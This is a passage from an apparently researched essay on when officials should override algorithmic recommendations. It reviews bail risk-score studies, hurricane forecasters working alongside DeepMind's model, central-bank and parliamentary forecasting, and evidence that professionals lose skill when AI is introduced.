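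Just before the law, about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, and judges set no money bail in only 32% of them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, who got the new recommendation, with those just above it, who didn't. Lenient decisions rose by around 40% for those below the cutoff relative to those above it.

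Some of that rise might have come from judges who had ignored the score until the law required them to consider it. To check, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Judges' reactions to that label before and after the law suggest that they were already using the score in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright attributes a rise of 30% to 40% to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors, whom judges could have recognised as low risk without the score.

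Albright's explanation is that judges fear blame. A judge's mistake is visible when someone she releases commits a crime, but not when she jails someone who would have behaved. After June 2011, a judge who released a moderate-risk defendant could blame the legislature. The same fear can also lead to detention, as when a judge jails a man at 15% risk because she fears the repercussions of ignoring advice to detain. Some judges may instead have accepted that an elected legislature was entitled to choose the threshold, which fits the data about equally well. Under either explanation, judges changed their decisions without learning anything new about the defendants.

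So a public body that writes recommendations has considerable power over officials who are free to ignore them. Albright cites similar evidence from American immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release, though the predictions changed at the same time. In an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright also found that some judges followed the new advice more than others, and that the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same score grew.

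Elections also affect how often judges override a risk score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges probably complied more because a crime by a released defendant would have been especially damaging to them so close to the election. An auditor who saw only the rise in compliance might wrongly conclude that they had come to trust the software.

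### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Showing a score in some cases and withholding it in others is the most direct way to test whether it helps. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin. The state's supreme court had ruled in the Loomis case that judges may consider risk scores when sentencing. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of a missed hearing, a new crime and a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. As Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, court staff gave the judge a printout if the case number ended in an even digit.

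The published analyses cover 1,891 people arrested in the trial's first year. The second row of the table comes from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), and the other rows can be calculated from the counts that Imai and colleagues give.

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signed promise | 74.8% | 74.4% |
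| Decision departed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Defendant missed a hearing | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Defendant arrested for a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Defendant arrested for a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The score brought the judge's decisions somewhat closer to the recommendations, but the judge released almost exactly the same share of people with it as without it, and they behaved about the same.

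A judge can err by releasing someone who then misses a hearing, or by demanding cash from someone who would have turned up anyway. The files show only the first kind of error, but the random split also makes it possible to compare how common the second kind is with and without the score. Defendants were split by the last digit of their case number, which is unrelated to their behavior, so about the same share of each group would turn up if released. If the judge releases fewer of these people in one group, she must be demanding cash needlessly from more of them there. With the score, 51.1% of defendants were released and turned up, compared with 51.6% without it. Needless demands for cash were therefore about half a point more common with the score, though their total number is unknown.

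With the score, the combined rate of visible errors was 0.8 points higher for missed hearings and 1.7 points lower for new crimes. Chance alone could easily move either figure by seven points, so the trial rules out a large effect but not a modest one in either direction.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the recommendations would have done worse than the judge if they had been followed automatically. This is compatible with the mid-Atlantic study, in which the software had to release as many people as each judge did. In Wisconsin, the researchers used the recommendations unchanged, and these called for cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in 25%. The recommendations' extra errors were largely demands for cash from people who would have behaved without it. A score can rank defendants better than a judge and still lead to worse decisions if its threshold for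 cash bail is too low.

They also tried a large language model in place of the judge, and it did worse too. The first version of that analysis dates from October 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### Child-abuse screeners and faulty scores

The bail studies measure whether overrides help on average. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers test whether officials notice when a particular score is wrong. Staff on the county's child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate with the help of a model that uses public records about the family to score each report from 1 to 20. Investigation is the default for the highest scores, and a supervisor must approve any exception.

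For a time, the fault gave the model wrong inputs for some calls, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. They reported in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

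This is one of the more encouraging results about human oversight, and the staff's working conditions may help explain it. Hotline staff talk to the caller, whose account the model doesn't use, and can look up the family's records themselves, so they base their view of the case on more than the score. Anthropic's analysts were in a much weaker position because they often had no view of their own when they got the agent's output.

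A wrong score in this study means one that differed from what the model should have displayed. The staff could often sense a malfunction, but the study doesn't show that they could improve on the model when it worked properly. That is harder to establish because the county learns much less about children whose reports it doesn't investigate, just as a court learns little about what the defendants it jails would have done if released.

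### One outcome or several

One objection to the bail studies is that they assess judges on a single outcome when the law may require them to consider more than that, so a judge with other aims can look like a bad forecaster. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. It is worse in sentencing, where a burglar's youth makes him more likely to reoffend but may also make him less blameworthy.

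Angelova and colleagues reply that they chose bail because the law lets judges in the city they studied consider only the risk of a missed hearing or a new crime, and the court tells judges so explicitly. A judge might still care more about violence than about missed hearings, so the researchers repeated the analysis for each kind of misconduct separately and then weighted each kind by its cost to society. With the weights, 91% of judges did worse than the software, compared with 90% before. Some judges might also accept more misconduct in return for treating white and non-white defendants more equally. About a third produced smaller racial gaps than the software, but the more accurate judges also tended to treat the two groups more equally. When the researchers split defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the software in each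 group.

This answers most of the objection for that city. A judge who frees a risky defendant because his children depend on him may be predicting the risk accurately but breaking her instructions. Angelova and colleagues accept that in such a case they could say only that the judge fell short of the legal mandate, not that she misjudged the risk. They also accept that their method doesn't apply to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims.

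In sentencing records from Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac, whose work Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found that judges departed from a risk tool's advice in patterns linked to age, marital status, employment and race. The first three were associated with lighter sentences, which could reflect legitimate mercy. But Black defendants got longer sentences than the advice implied, which is hard to defend on any lawful ground. Following the advice strictly would have meant less prison and slightly more reoffending. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much prison a legislature will accept to prevent a crime, which no one can determine from records of outcomes.

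New arrests may also be a poor measure of reoffending, because they depend partly on where the police patrol and many crimes lead to no arrest. Missed hearings are more reliable because the court observes them directly. The mid-Atlantic results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings.

### From simple scores to strong systems

Nearly all these officials were overruling very simple tools, since most court scores are short sums of points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one modern machine-learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Such tools are usually judged by how often they give a higher score to a defendant who goes on to misbehave than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would get this right 50% of the time, and the six bail tools in one review got it right 64% to 73% of the time. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges were therefore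 doing worse than a fairly weak predictor.

When Angelova and colleagues replaced the city's points-based score with a machine-learning model that used the same facts, misconduct fell by another 0.4 percentage points, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%. Roughly six judges did better than the points-based score, and about three of them would have done better than the machine-learning model.

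The gain was small because a short list of facts contains limited information, however well a model combines them. Larger gains would have to come from new facts, and Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the software the ones that the best judges already use. A current language model could read the entire file, including the police report and the court officer's notes. The case for overriding would then weaken, because the system would make fewer mistakes and the judge would have less information that the system lacked. She would still have whatever came up at the hearing, as long as the court held a proper one.

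It is much less clear how officials would treat such a system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign so far that judges rely too much on scores, and in Virginia the tool's influence shrank over time. But those judges saw a number on a form, from a tool that had a modest record and couldn't argue for its score. Anthropic's analysts worked with a fluent agent and mostly adopted its choices. Judges might defer as much to a system that could explain its recommendations. Or they might keep overriding more than half of the recommendations to detain, as the mid-Atlantic judges did, which would do more harm if the system were better.

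## Weather services, central banks and parliaments: the record of bodies that work with strong forecasts

Bail judges overruled fairly weak tools and seldom learned whether they had been right. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center work with a much stronger predictive system, and they find out within days whether their forecasts were more accurate than the system's.

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center issue an official forecast every six hours for every tropical storm in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. It predicts the position of the storm's centre and the strength of its winds at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, staff reconstruct each storm's actual path and compare the official forecasts and the models with it, using the same cases for both. The center also publishes the error of each official forecast, in records that go back to 1970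 (National Hurricane Center, 2026). Nobody could check a bail judge's decisions this way, because a forecast doesn't affect the storm, but jailing a defendant prevents anyone from seeing what they would have done if released.

### How forecasters turn models into a forecast

Some storms are harder to predict than others, so the average error in miles can mislead. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) therefore also gives each forecast's *skill*, which is the percentage by which its error is smaller than that of a simple program called CLIPER5. The program uses the storm's current motion and the paths of past storms, but no data on the state of the atmosphere. In 2025 the official two-day forecasts for the Atlantic missed by 53.4 nautical miles on average and had a skill of 72%, which implies that CLIPER5 missed by about 190. The centre also has a public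 target for this error under a law on government performance. The 2025 target was 52 nautical miles, so the centre had to report that it had narrowly failed to meet it.

A forecaster has about three hours to produce each forecast. The large physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, often take longer than that to run, so she takes the previous run and shifts it to match the storm's current position. She also has *consensus models*, which combine the results of several others. The simplest kind averages them, while the centre's "corrected consensus" weights each model by its past performance and adjusts for its known biases. In 2025 the centre added AI models to its real-time work for the first time, including one from Google DeepMind.

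Whether averaging helps depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Take two unbiased models whose typical errors (root mean square) are 100 and 150 miles. If the errors are uncorrelated, the plain average has a typical error of √(100² + 150²) ÷ 2, or about 90 miles, which is better than either model. If the correlation is 0.6, the typical error of the average is about 112 miles, which is worse than using the better model alone. The plain average beats the better model only when the correlation is below 0.25. With ideal weights, adding the weaker model can't hurt, but at a correlation of 0.6 those weights put 93% on the better model and reduce its typical error by less than half a mile.

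On the morning of October 8, 2026, Hurricane Isaias was crossing the Gulf, and the physics-based models predicted a track further west than the AI models did. In the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026), the forecaster on duty explained that the official track leaned towards DeepMind's model and the corrected consensus because they had been "our best performing track guidance this year". The centre publishes a discussion, signed by the forecaster, with every forecast. This practice comes about as close as any public body does to meeting Cofone's demand that officials answer for their reasoning, though the forecaster's reason here was the model's track record, not how the model had reached its answer.

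The official track that morning crossed the coast near the Alabama-Florida border. Isaias came ashore the next day near Destin, Florida, about 60 miles further east. That is an ordinary error for a forecast almost two days ahead, and the hurricane warning already covered Destin. The main physics-based systems did far worse. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by the company HurriLab, which found that they put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, while DeepMind's model had the time right to within a few hours three days ahead. An office that trusted only models it could explain would have given people on the Florida coast a worse forecast.

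### Whether the forecasters beat DeepMind's model

The centre's Atlantic track forecasts in 2024, before AI arrived, were the most accurate on record at every range, according to Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) in *Forecast Verification Report*. In 2025 the official Atlantic forecasts beat most models, including the consensus models, but DeepMind's model was slightly better from 12 to 72 hours ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the centre broke several of its own records, but DeepMind's model beat it from 48 hours onwards. These comparisons leave out the season's first two Atlantic storms and first five Pacific storms, because DeepMind's model wasn't yet available.

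Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that AI models beat the official forecast at nearly every range in 2025, but the centre's own figures support a narrower lead in the Atlantic.

The gap grew in 2026. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist at the Miami television station Local 10, reported figures that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, had compiled for storms up to September 6. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) puts DeepMind's advantage over the official track forecasts at up to 30% five days ahead. The official five-day forecasts for the Atlantic missed by an average of 162 nautical miles in 2025, so a 30% improvement on that would be about 49 nautical miles. On storm strength, the corrected consensus did best, and DeepMind's model and the official forecasts were about level.

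Lowry reported that DeepMind's model was still ahead on track forecasts in mid-October, according to Franklin's figures. The centre published its full figures for 2025 at the end of March 2026, so the final ones for 2026 are probably months away. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms in the Atlantic, of which only Isaias became a hurricane. The final figures will therefore contain little evidence about Atlantic hurricanes, and most of the evidence for 2026 must come from the Pacific.

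The forecasters could see DeepMind's output before they published. Franklin's charts use the version of the model that the centre classes as available in time, so anyone who had copied it would have had smaller five-day track errors. By that measure, the forecasters made their forecasts worse by departing from the model, just as most bail judges' overrides made their decisions worse.

At the start of the season, the centre had a fair case for not copying the model. Cangialosi's slides for the public, *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, point out that the best model often changes from one season to the next. One good year, with its first storms missing, was a short record compared with decades of experience with physics-based models. By September that argument was weaker, since the model had led for most of two seasons. The slides also call the centre's own forecast the best guidance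 for accuracy and consistency. That was reasonable for the period they cover, 2001 to 2025, but it didn't hold for track accuracy in 2026.

Some meteorologists hesitate for another reason. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) quotes Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, as saying that the model "makes us a little uncomfortable" because meteorologists like to know why an answer is right. Not knowing why is a good reason to keep checking the model, especially in weather unlike its training data, but it isn't evidence that the model is wrong about the current storm. A forecaster who adjusts every predicted track towards the models she understands will make less accurate forecasts.

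### What the forecasters still add

The forecasters' best results are on storm strength. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official strength forecasts beat every model at 12 and 96 hours and were about as good as DeepMind's at other ranges. When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica that October, they beat every model at nearly every range, according to the centre's director, Michael Brennan, in ECO Magazine's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season to End with Seasonal Activity Predicted Ranges* (2025). Brennan also told Meszaros that the centre's forecast beat DeepMind's model on the strength of Isaias. Brennan's examples are weaker evidence than the full season's results because he named storms on which his staff did well, but the season's results are consistent with them.

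The hardest storms to forecast are those that strengthen suddenly, by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues score these forecasts with the critical success index, which divides the number of correct warnings by the number of times that rapid strengthening was forecast, happened or both. If it happens ten times and forecasters predict it eight times, six of them correctly, the index is 6/12, or 50%. The index excludes the many days when forecasters rightly predicted no rapid strengthening. For 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts scored higher than the models in both oceans. But DeepMind's hurricane model was in use for only the last of those seasons, so the comparison is mostly with older models. In the eastern Pacific, some models also had smaller errors than the official forecasts beyond 36 hours, in a small number of cases.

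Aircraft measurements may explain part of this. On October 8, fresh wind measurements from two planes inside Isaias showed it strengthening, although the wind shear around it should have held it back. They helped the forecaster choose which models to believe, and he forecast further strengthening, towards the upper end of what the models gave. Like the judge with news about the hospital, he had new information about the case, but his forecast hardly amounted to an override, because DeepMind's model and the corrected consensus gave similar figures.

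Knowing a model's particular weaknesses also helps forecasters decide when to overrule it. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks very well in 2025, but its forecasts of strength were worse than a simple guess from past storms. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026, which cut the error to a third in tests on the previous season. The correction didn't yet cover the *ensembles*, the sets of many slightly different runs that forecasters rely on most. Because somebody scored the model's track and strength forecasts separately, a forecaster who follows it on a storm's path but ignores it on wind speed has good grounds for overruling it each time.

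Forecasters also give up some accuracy on purpose. Models can move a storm's predicted track back and forth every six hours, and a county that orders an evacuation can't reverse it that often. When the models shift, the centre tends to move its track part of the way and wait to see whether the shift lasts. Suppose a model moves a landfall 60 miles east and the centre moves its own 20. The official forecast will be 40 miles worse for six hours if the shift is real, but the centre will have spared a lot of people a false alarm if the model swings back.

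Local 10 gives the example of Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026. DeepMind's model had by far the smallest average track error, but its early forecasts jumped around while the official forecast track shifted steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic forecasts were also steadier than every model Cangialosi and colleagues compared them with.

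The centre may be knowingly accepting part of the 30% in exchange for steadier forecasts, but nobody has published how large that part is. The centre could find out by testing a program that moves its forecast a third of the way towards each new DeepMind run. That forecast would also be steady, and if it still beat the official one, steadiness would no longer be an argument for the human version. An institution that defends its overrides by citing a second goal ought to test whether a machine could meet that goal too.

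A longer record exists for ordinary weather. Novak, Bailey and colleagues studied another American office in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014). For about two decades, its forecasters had beaten the two main American models by 20% to 40% at predicting where at least an inch of rain would fall the next day. They beat the European model, which was better than the American ones, by 5% to 15%. At the rate the models were improving, the main global model would have needed about 13 years to match the forecasters' existing score.

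But the forecasters' advantage over raw models disappeared when statisticians combined many model runs and corrected their usual biases. The corrected combination was about as good as the forecasters on rain, even very heavy rain, and a corrected European ensemble was significantly better on maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead. This repeats Meehl's old result. The forecasters did improve on the raw models, but a formula could learn much of what they added.

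Novak and colleagues also sorted the temperature forecasts by how much the forecaster had changed a standard statistical forecast. Frequent small changes reduced the error by about 5%. Rare changes of 8°F or more reduced it by about 15%, and were usually in the right direction. That fits the advice to override seldom and only for a good reason. The statistical forecast was fairly weak, though, and a better one might already have included the same corrections.

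Their office responded by giving forecasters the best automated forecast as a starting point, encouraging them to change it only when they were highly confident, and showing them the scores soon afterwards. The forecasters' lead over the European rain model nearly doubled in five years, which suggests that people can learn when to disagree if they see the results quickly.

### Central banks: a few forecasts a year

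Most institutions have to wait much longer for their results. If an institution's overrides are right 60% of the time, it needs about 100 independent cases before that record is two standard errors above the 50% expected by chance. The Atlantic and the eastern Pacific together have about 30 named storms in an average year, so with one disagreement per storm the Hurricane Center would have 100 cases in three or four years. A central bank that forecasts inflation two years ahead, once a quarter, produces 40 forecasts in a decade, but they overlap so much that they cover only about five separate two-year periods. At that rate, the bank would need two centuries to collect 100 independent cases.

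A central bank's forecast usually passes through two rounds of human judgement. Staff economists run their models and adjust the results for things the models leave out, such as a new tax or a strike. Then the committee that sets interest rates discusses the forecast and may change it or make its own. At the Bank of England, the published forecast belongs to the committee. At the US Federal Reserve, the staff write one forecast and the policymakers publish separate projections, so economists can compare the two.

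The staff's adjustments seem to have been worth making, at least for inflation. Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright compared the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts since 1979 with statistical methods that used only the data available at the time. On inflation, the staff beat the best of those methods. On economic growth, most of the staff's advantage came from knowing more about the current quarter, much as hurricane forecasters benefit from aircraft observations. Once Faust and Wright allowed for that, a very simple equation did almost as well.

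The policymakers' changes helped less. In 2008 the economists Christina and David Romer examined how best to combine the staff's and the policymakers' forecasts to predict what happened. For inflation and unemployment, the best weights were about one on the staff forecast and zero on the policymakers', although the policymakers had seen the staff's figures before giving their own. The Romers also found signs that the committee had acted on the differences between the two forecasts when it set interest rates.

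Martin Ellison and Thomas Sargent replied that the policymakers may not have been trying to predict the most likely outcome. A careful committee might publish a forecast closer to a worst case and set interest rates to guard against it. If so, the Romers had scored a judgement about potential harm as if it were a prediction of the most likely outcome. This explanation can fit the data, but it also means that such a committee is hard to check, because it can defend almost any error if it publishes one number without saying whether it is an expectation or a precaution. A hurricane forecaster who gives up some accuracy to keep forecasts steady can at least show on a chart that they were steady.

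In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting after it had badly underestimated inflation. He found that the Bank's recent record was poor, but that other central banks and private forecasters had made similar mistakes. He was more critical of its forecasting tools. The software was out of date, and the main economic model had serious shortcomings that staff worked around with makeshift fixes. He recommended replacing or thoroughly overhauling the model, studying forecast errors routinely, and publishing alternative scenarios alongside the main forecast.

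The Bank's problem differs from the Hurricane Center's. Staff who correct a weak model by hand every quarter get plenty of practice at disagreeing with it. But unless they keep the model's own forecast and score it separately, nobody can tell which corrections helped, and they will be poorly prepared to judge a much better model when they get one. Keeping both the original and corrected forecasts would take the Bank very little effort.

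### Parliaments: forecasts from somebody else

Parliaments mostly get their forecasts from other bodies, often the government whose plans they are supposed to check. The US Congress dealt with this in 1974 by creating the Congressional Budget Office, whose economists work for Congress and not for the president. The office estimates what bills will cost and publishes reviews of how its past projections turned out. Members can compare its forecasts with the White House's, and any economist can later check both against the results.

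In 2025 the Senate set aside a Congressional Budget Office estimate without disputing it. Large parts of the 2017 tax cuts were about to expire, and extending them would cost roughly $3.8 trillion over ten years. The office normally measures a tax bill against current law, under which the cuts would have ended. On that basis, the year's main tax and spending bill added about $3.4 trillion to deficits. Republican senators instead measured it against current policy, which assumes that the cuts continue. This removed the $3.8 trillion from the calculation, so the same bill appeared to save about $0.4 trillion. Democrats objected, but the Senate upheld the choice on a party-line vote.

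Both calculations imply the same government debt in 2034, so the two sides weren't disagreeing about a prediction. There is a respectable argument for the senators' baseline. A family whose taxes stay the same may not think it has received a tax cut, and the office's own rules already assume that some expiring spending programmes will continue. But in 2017 Congress had given the cuts an expiry date partly because that kept their official cost down. Counting the expiry when it made the first bill look cheap, and ignoring it when it would have made the next one look expensive, is hard to explain by anything except convenience. White House officials also argued that the office was underestimating economic growth, a claim that, unlike the choice of baseline, could be checked against later figures.

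Congress also closed an office that advised it, the Office of Technology Assessment. Founded in 1972, the office wrote long reports on technical questions for members of both parties. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut Congress's own spending stopped funding it, saving a little over $20 million a year. Critics called its reports slow and said that other bodies could do the work. Some also remembered its sceptical studies of missile defence. None of this showed that its reports were wrong. Congress never repealed the law that set up the office, so it still exists legally but has no staff. Another congressional agency, the Government Accountability Office, later expanded its work on technology.

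Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, created in 2010, produces the official forecasts on which the government bases its budgets. The finance minister may disagree with them but is supposed to tell Parliament why. That is a sensible rule for overrides, but in September 2022 the government avoided it by announcing about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing a forecast, though the office had offered to prepare one. The pound and government bonds fell sharply, and within weeks the government had dropped most of the plan.

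The market's reaction shows that members of Parliament had lost their main means of checking the plan just when they needed it, though it doesn't prove that the missing forecast would have been right. In 2024 Parliament passed a law requiring the office to assess any sufficiently large package of tax and spending measures. The law makes it more visible when someone ignores the assessment, but it doesn't oblige anyone to believe it.

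Parliaments had even less time to examine epidemic models. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London estimated that Britain would have about 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 if nobody did anything to stop it. The government announced a lockdown a week later, and the House of Commons approved the regulations only in May. Members couldn't run the model, whose code wasn't public until late April, and they had no model of their own. Nobody could test the estimate against the actual death toll either, because Britain did act to stop the virus.

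That autumn Parliament did slightly better. On October 31, ministers and their advisers presented a second lockdown with a chart that included a scenario of up to 4,000 deaths a day. Outside researchers noticed that the scenario used old data and was already well above the actual count. A Commons committee questioned the government's chief scientific and medical advisers about it on November 3, before the House approved the lockdown by 516 votes to 38.

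The vote may still have been right, because the case for a lockdown didn't depend on the worst scenario. The members who questioned the chart were no better at epidemiology than the people who had made it, but they could draw on outsiders who compared a published number with the latest deaths, and the advisers had to answer at a hearing. Some of the government's critics in Parliament disliked lockdowns whatever the numbers were, and a sound objection to the chart was useful to them too. A parliament can reject a forecast for both a good reason and a convenient one, and readers can't tell the two apart from the record of the vote.

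Parliaments have so far used AI mainly for office work such as transcribing debates and translating and summarising documents. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international association of parliaments, published guidelines in December 2024 that call for human oversight of such systems. Transcripts are easy to check against a recording, but summaries need more care. A member who reads a two-page summary of 400 submissions on a bill won't know which objections it left out, and no later event will reveal the omission the way a hurricane's actual path reveals errors in its forecast.

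## How the capacity to disagree erodes: follow-up studies and mathematical models

Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center still write their own forecast every six hours, even for storms whose paths a model predicts better, so they get regular practice. Most automation takes that practice away, and in 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this is a problem for the people who supervise the machine.

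Bainbridge, writing about process plants and aircraft, observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave a person to watch the controls and take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires skill at running the plant by hand, which the operator no longer gets to practise. Because the operator has to step in when conditions are unusual, the job takes more skill than running the plant on ordinary days. An operator who has only been watching must also first work out what state the plant is in, which someone who had been in control all morning would already know.

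*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) notes, in summarizing Bainbridge's argument, that reliability makes this worse. Operators get practice when the machine fails, and a machine that fails once every ten years gives them almost none. The problem can stay hidden for a long time, because the first people to supervise a new machine learned the job before it arrived. Bainbridge also saw the difficulty that the bail judge faces. If a computer makes the decisions because it makes them better than the operator does, the operator is badly placed to check them.

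A court has more time than a control room because a judge can adjourn, but somebody still has to know how to decide the case without the score.

### Bowel examinations in Poland and Norway

The best-known measurements of skill erosion from AI come from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark suspicious growths live on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

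Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared the examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026) of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. That is a fall of six percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

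Other things may also have changed. After the software arrived, the centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without it, The Hospitalist reports. This makes the later patients examined without AI comparable to those examined with it, but not to the patients who came three months earlier. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, and tired doctors may miss more. The fall was larger in centres that had started with higher rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but a centre that has just had an unusually good three months will tend to fall back anyway.

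*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, because Norway's national registry records these without waiting for a laboratory result.

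| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed | Range the data allow after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 23% to 31% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 27% to 39% |

The last column adjusts for which doctor did each examination by applying Pedersen and colleagues' odds ratios to the detection rates in the first phase. This removes nearly all of the lasting gain suggested by the inexperienced doctors' 36.3%, because the doctors who had found the fewest polyps from the start did a much smaller share of the examinations in the third phase. The odds ratios don't adjust for changes in the patients, who were older in the third phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make polyps more likely, so they could hide a small loss.

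Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss in either group. But the range for the experienced doctors goes down to 23%, so the trial can't rule out a fall almost as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a change of five points, and by a rough calculation it had only about one chance in three of detecting a true fall of three points among the experienced doctors. The evidence on the inexperienced group is even weaker because three of its seven members did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the third phase.

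The AI also made no detectable difference to the experienced Norwegians while they were using it. Some found its sound signal disturbing, and they may have largely ignored it. If they never came to rely on it, losing it would have had little effect on them.

The choice of measure could matter too. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, most of the extra adenomas that doctors found with AI were under 10 mm, and many were no larger than 5 mm. The Polish measure counted adenomas of any size, but a Norwegian doctor could have stopped noticing the smallest growths and still scored the same as before.

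Pedersen and colleagues emphasize timing most. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients in the same weeks, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the decline among the Polish doctors may be real but temporary. It might even reflect reduced attention more than lost skill. An endoscopist who has spent the morning with software pointing out polyps may search less carefully without it in the afternoon. In another study they cite, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the software was on.

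That would be little help to a court or a tax office. Officials there overrule a system while they are using it every day, as the Polish doctors were. If their attention returns only after the system is gone, it is too late to overrule it.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after AI was introduced and found no decline in their unaided detection. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But endoscopists may improve over three years anyway, which could hide any skill lost through using AI. Improvement could also have hidden a loss among the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, who were on average 17 months further into the study in the third phase than in the first. None of these studies had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. A better trial would randomly assign doctors, instead of patients, to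 work with or without AI for a year, and then test them all without it.

### Other jobs, and what the studies measured

Several studies have tested how people perform once an AI tool is taken away. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers learned a new software library. Those who relied on AI gained little speed and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code unaided. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor solved more practice problems but then scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had never had it. Both groups failed to acquire a new skill rather than losing an old one, and failing to learn may matter more to an institution that trains its own staff.

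A second version of the tutor gave hints without answers, and students who used it did no worse in the exam. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* (2026) reports a similar result for surgical trainees who used a robot to sew up wounds in kidney tissue. Those who had been shown an expert's path on the screen stayed ahead of the others in three tests without it. The students with hints had still solved every problem themselves, and the trainees had made every stitch, so a tool that shows people how to do a task may build skill even if one that does the task for them does not.

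Airline pilots are the classic case of skill loss from automation. In simulator tests by Casner and Schooler, pilots had kept their hand-flying skills fairly well, but 38% failed basic mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's situation. This suggests that the mental part of a job fades sooner than the physical part, which would be a concern for judges, whose work is mostly mental. But the pilots took the tests only after long use of automation, so the results don't show how much skill they had lost. The evidence on satellite navigation is even harder to interpret. People who used it more over three years had a larger decline in spatial memory, but people with a failing sense of direction also have more reason to use it.

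People often cite these studies alongside others that measured opinions. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* asked lung specialists in several countries how large they thought the risk of deskilling was. In a Boston Consulting Group survey, about half of the business leaders said they already saw skills declining. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, questioned between 21 and 36 students and staff at a German university three times over six months. Participants became less confident that they could prove their answers to harder problems were right. Their accuracy, with ChatGPT allowed, ranged from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the hardest, but this doesn't show a decline over time.

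None of these studies tested judges, tax inspectors or government economists. Sánchez classes the evidence that doctors lose their unaided skill as a signal worth investigating, because it comes from single studies or weak designs. The evidence is even weaker for public officials, because findings about spotting polyps may not apply to assessing case files.

### A simple illustration

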